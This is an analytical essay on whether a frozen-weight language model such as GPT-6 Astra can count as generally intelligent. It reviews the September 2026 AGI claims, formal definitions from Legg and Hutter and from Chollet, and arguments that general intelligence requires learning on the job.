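# What general intelligence means for a fixed, non-learning AI model, and how it could be tested

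## What a fixed model is and why its generality is disputed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with general intelligence, meaning it can handle a wide range of problems, as a person can, rather than only one kind, such as chess. Most people who use the term mean roughly human-level ability, though definitions vary widely. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, the name caught on after Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested it in 2002 to researchers who were looking for a book title. They felt that "artificial intelligence" had come to cover spam filters.

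The current argument centres on large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Nearly all of them are fixed models, which means that their developers train them and then leave the numbers inside them unchanged after release. A fixed model is therefore the same after a year of use, whereas a person learns a job by doing it for a year. Whether a fixed model can count as generally intelligent became a public dispute in September 2026, when executives at OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here.

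### Training and use

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which controls how strongly activity in one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, so the network's output is noise. To train a language model, the developer's software feeds the network a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over an enormous amount of text, the weights come to encode grammar, facts about the world and something like habits of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. Developers then adjust the weights further, for instance by using people's ratings of the model's answers to favour the kind of answer the developers want.

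All of that happens before release. Afterwards the weights stay frozen, so a user telling the model it did a good job does not change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains.

When the model is in use, it receives text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the string, and runs the network again. A long answer takes thousands of these runs. None of them changes the weights, so the network itself keeps no record of them, and the next user's conversation uses the same weights. Answers differ because the inputs differ and because picking a token usually involves some chance.

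The context window is what the model can take into account at one time. These windows have become large. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for about two million tokens, or some 25 novels. A chat assistant seems to remember something from ten minutes ago only because the earlier exchange is still in the window. If it recalls something from last month, other software has saved a note and put it back in the window. Transformer gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which stores information from chats in a separate database, and compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

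The harness is the software that passes the model its inputs, runs its tools and keeps its notes. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Claims about what "the model" can do nearly always describe the weights and harness together.

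It helps to distinguish in-context learning from continual learning. In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using material in its context window, without any change to its weights. For example, a model shown a few worked examples of an invented code may then use the code correctly, but it loses the ability when the examples are removed. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this in 2020. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing earlier learning. Neural networks are bad at keeping earlier learning because training on something new adjusts the weights and overwrites what they held before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old material with the new, or they can retrain the model on everything.

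Retraining produces a new set of weights, so "fixed" describes a model between updates. ChatGPT has improved since 2022 largely because OpenAI kept replacing the model inside it. Google's Titans architecture is a borderline case. It attaches a small memory module to a larger frozen network, and the module updates its own weights whenever the input differs from what it predicted. Such a system is not strictly fixed, even though most of it never changes.

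Psychologists distinguish fluid from crystallised intelligence, which helps to locate what is missing. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems, where earlier knowledge gives little help. Crystallised intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill, such as a vocabulary, the rules of contract law or how to wire a plug. In people, fluid intelligence builds crystallised intelligence, because someone who works out a problem by reasoning knows the answer from then on.

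A fixed model's crystallised knowledge stops growing when its training ends, although the harness can give it documents to read. The model can still reason about a new problem, because it does so through repeated runs over the text in its window, which don't require any change to its weights. However, the weights retain nothing from that reasoning. Huxiu reports an example from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind ARC-AGI-3. When staff there replayed the runs of OpenAI's newest model, they found that it had written down the rules of an unfamiliar game in its own shorthand, practically an algebra for that game. The shorthand was lost when the task ended, whereas a person who had devised a useful notation could use it in the next game. A harness could in principle save such notes to a file, but people disagree about how far that makes up for the weights not changing.

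### The claims of September 2026

That model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. But he was less definite than the headlines. He granted that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, whom Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. OpenAI's official account did not use the term "AGI", as The Next Web (2026) pointed out.

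The background to the remark about a spiritual concept is OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft, which once provided that Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. According to Huxiu, the two companies added a profit-based trigger in 2023 and a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration in October 2025, then replaced the whole mechanism with fixed dates in April 2026. By September, then, saying "AGI" had no effect under that contract, and nobody had to satisfy a contractual test before using the word. The Huxiu article declines to infer a motive from this, which seems right. OpenAI's leaders also disagreed about whether the company had reached AGI. Within about ten days of Brockman's remarks, chief executive Sam Altman had said that the company was not quite at AGI and expected an internal system that he would call AGI by the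 end of the year, while research chief Mark Chen put it 80% of the way there.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, went further on 6 September, posting that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built OpenAI's data-centre campus in Abilene, Texas, for which Nvidia had supplied the chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the claim, though that doesn't show whether Huang was right. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had already announced the achievement of AGI in March, more than five months before Astra came out. If AGI existed in March, Astra's results cannot be what established it.

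Neither man offered a definition or a test. Brockman came closest in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the launch. The interviewer suggested that AGI has to do with learning, and asked whether a model that writes things down is enough or whether AGI needs one that learns continuously. Brockman answered that whether memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that the whole system should behave like something that "can learn from you, that can adapt to what your needs are". On this view, learning is part of AGI but the harness can supply it, so frozen weights alone don't rule AGI out. The view is still far from a test, because Brockman did not say how much the system must learn, how fast, or for how long it must keep what it has learned.

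Critics focused on the missing definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of current AI, replied to Huang within hours that he had given "no evidence and no definitions". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He also described ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that Brockman had celebrated, as a measure of fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which is one of several parts of intelligence. ARC Prize had said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

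Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* fairly accused the sceptics of changing their criteria. Marcus had helped to write one definition of AGI, then argued from a different list of ten requirements, several of which Forrester thought closer to superintelligence. Forrester itself judged Astra an early and barely competent AGI, based on its learning, collaboration and tool building. But Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that Forrester's analysts conceded that the learning they had observed was confined to a single session. This concession is the most important point for a fixed model, because readers who think that learning has to last will take it as a reason not to call the model an AGI.

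The dispute continued after OpenAI abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores came more from heavy prompt optimisation than from general intelligence. The gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, which is part of that case, supports only the narrower conclusion that performance depends on how much of its own reasoning the model can keep between moves. People who had to forget their reasoning after every move would presumably do worse too.

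### Comparing Astra with the tests on offer

The most systematic response came from the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, dated 10 September 2026, begins by noting that neither claim came with a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The Society therefore collected the tests that researchers have proposed and looked for Astra's results on each.

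The collection is mixed. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a machine has to converse as a human would. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires machines to be able to do the jobs that people do for pay. The collection also includes newer benchmarks and a list of ten tasks from Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

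Results from tests of Astra itself are uneven. The Society cites OpenAI's figures of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step workflows. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, it lists "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. It found no evaluation of Astra for some other proposed abilities. The Society concluded, according to Diario TI, that the published evidence does not yet support the claim that Astra has reached AGI, and it distinguished untested abilities from failed tests.

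This bookkeeping is necessary because calling a fixed model generally intelligent is a claim about one particular set of weights, and another model's success is at best indirect evidence for it. The Society's example is a proposed proof for a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which OpenAI disclosed within the same few days. By OpenAI's account, a different and more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. Relying on evidence from earlier models is less worrying for conversation, since it would be surprising if Astra were worse at it than its predecessors, though nobody in the Society's comparison had measured that.

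More test results would not have settled the dispute, because experts disagree about what the tests should measure. Musser put the question to three of them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, published in Scientific American on 17 September.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI arrived years ago. He treats generality as independent of level of ability, so the first large language models could be general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He argues that mastering next-word prediction takes knowledge of the world as well as grammar, and that a model that has mastered it will attempt an open-ended range of requests. This argument doesn't require the weights to change after training, so by his standard a fixed model from 2023 is already general.

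Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objects to how the models get their abilities. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being, would learn and reason better, and would be trained on far less text, without needing the entire internet first. Much of this objection is about training. A model could keep learning every day after release and still fail Bach's standard if it needed a huge amount of text to learn each new skill.

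Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, used Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. He said the speed was worth having. But requiring a machine to do things Goertzel cannot sets a standard well above ordinary human level, one that most people would fail in most fields.

### Three questions

These exchanges mix at least three questions, and answering one does not answer the others. One is what general intelligence would require of a model whose weights no longer change, and in particular whether it requires lasting learning, as Brockman's interviewer suspected, or only that the model can already do a great deal.

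Even if people agreed on what general intelligence means, they would still have to decide what evidence could show that a model has it. Candidates include success on a wide range of tasks (breadth), success on tasks that differ in kind from those in training (transfer), and the ability to take over a person's job when given the same instructions and training that person would get (replaceability). A model might do well on one of these and badly on another, as Astra's scattered scores suggest.

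OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Business Standard, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A definition like this leads people to check hiring and wage figures for signs that AGI has arrived. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. If she is right, employment could rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with how intelligent a model is, so we need to ask whether these figures are evidence about AGI at all before interpreting them.

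## What the main definitions say about a system that has stopped learning

Published definitions of general intelligence disagree about whether it depends on what a system can already do or on what it can learn to do. The difference seldom matters for people. Nobody is born knowing chess or contract law, so a person who can do many such things must have been able to learn them. The difference matters for a fixed model because it can already do a great deal even though its weights no longer change.

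*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) maps the best-known definitions on two axes. The first is this difference between AI that can already do tasks and AI that can learn to do them. The second is scope: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The map leaves out subjective experience, on the grounds that nobody has a test for it. One co-author, Yann LeCun, is a pioneer of neural networks who doubts that large language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

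Definitions based on the range of an educated adult's abilities are about what a system can do, and so is OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work. The best-known definition based on the ability to learn is in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019).

If general intelligence is defined by what a system can do, frozen weights don't rule it out unless the required abilities include something like forming lasting memories. An evaluator only has to list the abilities and test for them. In a 2026 article in Nature, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued that current AI already has general intelligence by reasonable standards. Patrick Lin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objected after a quick look that their argument seemed to depend on the Turing test and on behaviourism, which judges minds by outward behaviour. If he read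 it correctly, their argument doesn't depend on whether a model keeps learning.

### The objection to the word "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues think nearly all existing definitions of AGI fail. They require a definition to describe something that could exist, to use the word "general" consistently, and to provide a way of measuring progress. They call Chollet's definition inconsistent because he concedes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. OpenAI's definition appears twice in their table, under different names and with different faults.

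Their main argument against generality uses Wolpert and Macready's 1997 No Free Lunch theorem. The theorem shows that any two optimisation methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem weighted equally. For example, suppose a device has printed 1, 1, 1 and we must guess whether the next digit is 0 or 1. If every four-digit sequence is equally likely, then 1, 1, 1, 0 is as likely as 1, 1, 1, 1, so predicting a repeat does no better than predicting a change. A method can beat chance only if some sequences are more likely than others and the method favours the likely ones.

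Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no system can be good at everything. They add that a system with finite energy and infinitely many tasks would have, in the limit, no energy for any of them. They think people are limited too. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write, so he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

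The theorem does not fully support this conclusion, because it counts every conceivable problem equally, including a vast number with no pattern to find. Legg and Hutter had already pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that it does not apply to measures like theirs, which weight problems unequally. Chollet concludes from it only that a learner needs some assumptions about its world. He does think human intelligence is specialised, but on separate evidence. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points and very bad at finding the longest. The energy argument also depends on each task needing its own share of the budget, but one skill can help with several tasks, as reading does with law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, though they note that training on one task sometimes harms another.

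In December 2025, before the paper appeared, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", The Decoder reported. Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, which he calls generality in the Turing machine sense. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence, because their limited memory, time and attention let them handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks, and they don't notice the ones they are missing.

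Much of this disagreement is about a word, since both sides accept that people specialise and can learn a great many things. But the mention of Turing machines matters for fixed models, because a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, works from a fixed table of rules. It reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and anything it picks up along the way is stored there. So generality in Hassabis's sense does not obviously require changing weights, if the system has enough external memory and can use it reliably. Hassabis was not making a case for current models, though. Fortune (2026) reported him saying in January that the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI.

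The No Free Lunch argument applies as much to a person who learns every day as to a frozen network, so it cannot show that fixed models in particular lack general intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, a concept that has more to do with learning. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. They expect specialised systems to do best, and write that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry.

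Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that definitions based on learning have an obvious metric, whereas definitions based on performance need an ever-growing list of tasks. This seems to overstate the advantage of learning-based definitions. Anyone who measures the speed of adaptation still has to choose the tasks, and the paper doesn't specify what makes a task useful. "Speed" is also ambiguous, because a fixed model might read a manual in seconds but need many more worked examples than a person would. Nor does the metric cover how long a skill lasts. A model that acquires a skill in its context window and loses it an hour later could score well, though Goldfeder and colleagues clearly have other kinds of system in mind.

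### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed this definition mathematically.

In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The record of everything sent so far is the history. Almost any game, test or practical problem fits this scheme, because the rewards determine what counts as success. The agent's intelligence is then

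Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in the set E.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, considered as a policy. A policy is a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment. It is also a rule, giving the probability of each possible observation and reward after a given history.
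- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string almost always has high complexity.
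- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The weights reward Occam's razor, because simple environments count most and an agent that tries simple explanations first will do well in them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost every environment. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula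 as a definition and leave finding tests that approximate it to later work.

The formula has no term for what happens inside the agent. Legg and Hutter remark that π could even be a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. One network might adjust its weights after every reward, while a frozen network rereads the record of past rewards before each move. If both would respond to every possible history in the same way, they are the same policy and get the same score. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It considers every environment compatible with its history, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the best expected future reward. The most intelligent agent possible on this measure is therefore fixed, in the sense that its rule for choosing actions never changes.

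### Two fixed rules, one of which learns

A small game shows how a player can learn while following an unchanging rule. One of two buttons always gives a point and the other never does. The player has ten rounds and starts without knowing which button is which. The table compares two strategies.

| Rule | Points if left pays | Points if right pays | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always press left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
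| Try left, then keep to the button that pays | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

We could print either rule on a card before the game and never change it. Someone following "try left" would still find out in the first round which button pays and use that in the second, so a player can learn during the game while following a fixed rule. No strategy can average more than 9.5 points, because the first press is a guess. Dividing the points by ten keeps the total reward within Legg and Hutter's limit, and if the two versions of the game are equally complex, they carry equal weight.

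Following "try left" requires knowing what happened in earlier rounds. A fixed model can do this if all ten rounds take place in one conversation, because the earlier results are in its context window. If the conversation restarts after round five and nothing carries over, the model has to try left again. This wastes a second press if right is the paying button, so the model's average falls to 9. With s separate conversations, the average is 10 − s/2. When every round is a new conversation, the average is 5, the same as always pressing left.

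Forgetting lowers a model's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but frozen weights don't in themselves. The history in their framework grows without limit, while a context window is finite. A fixed model will therefore lose reward in any environment where the right action depends on information that has dropped out of the window, unless the harness has saved it.

Goldfeder and colleagues criticise this definition for emphasising ability over adaptability. The button game suggests that this is unfair, because an agent that does not know which environment it is in can only do well across many of them by finding out. A high score therefore requires adaptability. Ability can be tested separately from learning on a list of school subjects, but not across every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter count their measure as a dynamic test, in which the person gets feedback and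 has to improve, rather than a static test, which checks what someone knows at one time.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up each reply in a gigantic table of questions and answers. If a similar table covered enough environments, a machine using it would be extremely intelligent on Legg and Hutter's measure. Many people will find this hard to accept, but Legg and Hutter accept it, saying that they do not care how a system works if it can solve a huge range of problems. Their position is consistent, but it means that a system scores no higher for working out an answer than for looking it up.

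### Chollet's definition

Chollet starts from the premise that developers can give a system skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. For example, a program could master any video game by storing a huge number of game situations, each with a good move, and looking up the nearest match. We could infer little from its skill about how it would cope with anything else.

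He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test goes beyond the practice. In schematic form:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ value of the task × expected value of ( skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ) ]

The value of a task reflects how much we care about it, so tasks nobody cares about count for nothing. The other quantities, apart from skill, come from comparing program lengths, and are based on the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the fraction of the information in that program that the system had before practising. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during practice, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the program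 that would still be missing if we had the system as it was at the start and the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly. If nothing is missing, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, however well the system performs.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with equal generalisation difficulty and priors of 0.2 each. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.6, their denominators (priors plus experience) are 0.4 and 0.8, so the quicker learner scores twice as high.

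Chollet's formula, by contrast, gives almost no credit to a program that contains the "try left" rule from the beginning. The program plays the button game as well as anything can, but it had the solution before the first round, so whoever devised the rule did the intelligent part. Block's giant table gets almost no credit for the same reason.

Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only true one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, questions whether the ordinary notion of intelligence, which is broad and untidy, reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills. It does allow that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. The distinction matters for fixed models because much of the capacity produced by learning can remain after the learning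 stops.

### Whether a fixed model is the learner or the product

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system from the skill programs it produces. During training, the system produces a program for the task, the program responds to a situation, and the system uses the feedback to update itself and produce a better program. After training, the final program is tested without the system. Chollet attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that made it. A skill program can have working memory and adapt to new situations within its task, but Chollet describes it as a "frozen" version of what the system could do when it produced the program.

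This sounds like a fixed model, and one of his examples is closer still. He writes that the procedure that builds and trains a game-playing neural network is an intelligent system, while the network it outputs, running in inference mode, is a skill program. Inference mode means use without further training, as with a released language model. If a fixed model is a skill program, it may be very skilled, but it has no intelligence in Chollet's sense, general or otherwise. Any intelligence would belong to the training process and the people who designed it.

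But the network in the example plays one game, whereas a language model can produce solutions to tasks that its developers never considered. Chollet's formal definition could cover such a model. In his definition, an intelligent system has a state, a function that turns the state into skill programs, and a function that updates the state after feedback. The state is a string of binary digits and need not consist of weights. For a fixed model, the state could be the text in the context window. The model would update it by adding what it had just seen and tried, and the skill program could be a piece of code or a set of written instructions for the task. Another of Chollet's examples of an intelligent system is a program that examines a puzzle and writes a second program to solve it. A fixed model does the same when it studies an unfamiliar puzzle and writes working code.

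If that makes the fixed model an intelligent system, its score depends on how efficiently it learns within the window. The shorthand that GPT-6 Astra devised for an unfamiliar game would be evidence of skill acquisition, and the model's efficiency would depend on how much play it needed to devise it. Losing the shorthand afterwards would not lower the score, because Chollet simplifies the mathematics by assuming that a system begins each new task with only its built-in priors and carries nothing over from earlier tasks. A fixed model that starts a fresh conversation for each task fits this assumption. Chollet says that the framework can be extended to lifelong learning, and forgetting would then presumably lower the model's score.

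The model's original training counts as part of its priors if we measure from release, and as experience if we measure from the start of training. Both are in the denominator, so a fixed model gets little credit for tasks that resemble its training text. However, only relevant information counts, so having read all of case law barely lowers a model's score on a puzzle about coloured shapes. A fixed model therefore has its best chance of a high score on unfamiliar tasks. Chollet also recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, which rules out a fair comparison with people on many of the tasks language models do best. He designed his ARC puzzles to get around this problem.

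Chollet does not settle which description is right, and he calls the skill program a conceptual device for describing what a system can do at a given time. It seems reasonable to choose the description according to the task. "Skill program" fits a fixed model well when it translates a routine letter, because it is using a skill that training put into its weights. When it has to work out the rules of something new, it is producing a skill it did not have before. The definition does not require weights to change, so fixed weights alone do not rule out calling the model an intelligent system. That label does not make the model generally intelligent. Chollet treats general intelligence as a matter of degree, tied to a scope of tasks, so someone would still have to choose the scope and decide how much is enough.

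### Weak and strong AGI

A proposal from online debates about AI risk instead splits the term. "Strong AGI" would mean a system that can do everything an average person can do on a computer, given the training a person would get. "Weak AGI" would mean a system that reasons at human level but may lack other abilities, such as perception, long-term memory or online (continual) learning. "Baby AGI" would mean a system that solves new problems at a level below the human average but still well within the human range.

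The proposal lowers the bar because many definitions require AGI to do anything that any human can do. That would take Einstein's talent for physics along with the best abilities of everyone else, which no one person has. If people are our standard example of general intelligence, a definition that excludes them must be wrong. Supporters also worry that a very high bar makes AGI look distant and so hides how quickly AI is improving.

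A fixed model could be a weak AGI. To be a strong AGI, it would have to take in whatever training the task requires through its context window and notes, which is much harder.

Opponents say that this departs from the term's historical meaning. For years before large language models existed, people who wrote about the dangers of AGI meant a system that could do the things that make humanity powerful, most of which are beyond most individuals. Someone who has spent years reading that AGI might kill everyone will assume that an announcement of AGI refers to that kind of system. Defenders of the split reply that the gravest warnings were mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that people don't need to keep a muddled term when they can easily say which kind of AI they mean.

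The historical record is less clear than the objection suggests. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years ago. He added that they still cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The objection is stronger against calling a fixed model "AGI" without qualification, as Jensen Huang did, than against calling it "weak AGI", because listeners can tell from the adjective that something is missing. But the adjective doesn't settle whether lasting learning is essential to general intelligence or a useful addition to it, which depends on arguments about intelligence rather than on the choice of label.

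## The argument that general intelligence requires learning

The main philosophical case against calling a fixed model generally intelligent has three steps:

1. General intelligence includes the ability to acquire new skills from little experience.
2. A fixed model cannot do this.
3. Therefore, a fixed model is not generally intelligent.

Anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The first premise is about what general intelligence is, so examples of people and imaginary machines can count for or against it. The second is about how models behave, so only experiments can settle it. Chollet's definition implies the first premise, but many people who have never seen his formula find the premise obvious.

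### Figuring out what one does not know

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gives one of the clearest accounts of why learning seems central to general intelligence. In *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence*, he points out that when developers want today's AI to do a new task, they gather data, build training environments and produce a new AI. He uses "AGI" to mean a single design whose copies could learn every job in the economy by themselves. His example is the human brain, which has hardly changed in 100,000 years, yet an ordinary person can learn to drive a car or use a computer mouse with a few hours of practice.

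In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes thinks that nobody would need to do research and development to fit real AGI to each new use, such as industrial design. People already manage without it, he writes. They all share roughly one brain design, and anyone who takes up industrial design "can just figure it out". He contrasts his view with those of economists, who tend to expect that people will have to do this work, and many AI researchers, who expect that other AIs will eventually do it.

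By this standard, a system can lack a skill and still be general. The neuroscientist Blake Richards had doubted that one system would ever fold proteins, manage traffic and chat about your grandmother's visit. Byrnes answered, in *Response to Blake Richards*, that a general AI that could not fold proteins would download AlphaFold, the program that predicts their shapes. If AlphaFold did not exist, the AI would read the papers and try to invent it. He imagines giving the young mathematician John von Neumann the relevant literature, a computing cluster and thirty years for each problem. Folding proteins has almost nothing in common with directing traffic, but working out how to build a system for each draws on some of the same abilities. This is also a fair reply to Goldfeder and colleagues, who did not want the same AI to fold both proteins and laundry, since a general system could build a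 specialist for each.

A fixed model that searches for a paper, reads it and writes a program is doing a short version of what Byrnes describes, though he would say that it cannot get nearly as far as von Neumann could. When he drew a similar contrast in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), a reader objected that the difference was one of degree, and that longer context windows, more senses, a robot body and better reasoning would gradually turn language models into the kind of AI he had in mind. Byrnes replied that he was not writing for people who already imagined such a future, which does not answer the objection.

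### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, took up the subject after spending over a hundred frustrating hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these jobs, which he found impressive, but they did not improve with practice as his human editors did.

Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having touched the instrument before. When this student fails, the teacher improves the notes for a third. Patel thinks no child would learn this way, however good the notes became, because playing depends on listening to the sound and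 adjusting.

Patel finds that models do improve within a session. When he writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them and shows it the result, its next suggestions are often good. What the model picked up about his taste is lost when the session ends. Summaries only partly solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, compresses long sessions into a summary, and Patel has seen it undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out why the change was made.

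Patel's essay separates learning from intelligence, so it supports the first premise less than it seems to. He writes that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements, and that raw intelligence matters less. He even attributes "baby general intelligence" to a model that built a working application from a vague description. So one can agree with everything he says about transcripts, prefer to hire a person, and still call a fixed model intelligent.

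Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a reply to Patel that people often treat the speed at which someone learns a job as part of intelligence. He distinguished intelligence with short feedback loops, the kind IQ tests measure, from intelligence with long ones. The two go together in people, but AI systems are relatively worse at the second. His account seems to fit ordinary usage better than Patel's, though it doesn't settle which kind we should call "intelligence" when a system is much better at one than the other. Greenblatt also thought that simple retraining would probably fix the podcast tasks. He may be right, but a fixed model can't retrain itself, so the developer would have to do it.

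By the end of the year, Patel was closer to accepting the premise. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he noted that AI companies were paying for special training environments to teach models to use web browsers and Excel, whereas people don't need to practice in advance on every program they might use. He argued that either models would soon learn on the job, which would make that training pointless, or AGI was not imminent.

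### AlphaStar and the meaning of "having a skill"

In online debates in late 2025, some people made a harsher version of the argument, that a large collection of skills is not general intelligence if the system learned them slowly and cannot change them. Their main example was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated a large set of human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against versions of itself to reach Grandmaster level.

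Even if professional players played sixteen hours a day from birth and took until the age of 35 to turn professional, they would have only about 23 years of total playing time. Both assumptions greatly favor AlphaStar, yet its 60,000 years of play is still about 2,600 times as much, so people learned the game more than 2,500 times faster.

The comparison leaves out what the person knew beforehand. A beginner at StarCraft already understands armies, walls, ambushes and running out of money, whereas AlphaStar started with none of this. More importantly for a fixed model, the figure measures training efficiency. We can't infer from it how many examples a finished language model needs when someone explains a new game to it, just as we can't infer how fast someone will learn a card game from how long they spent in school.

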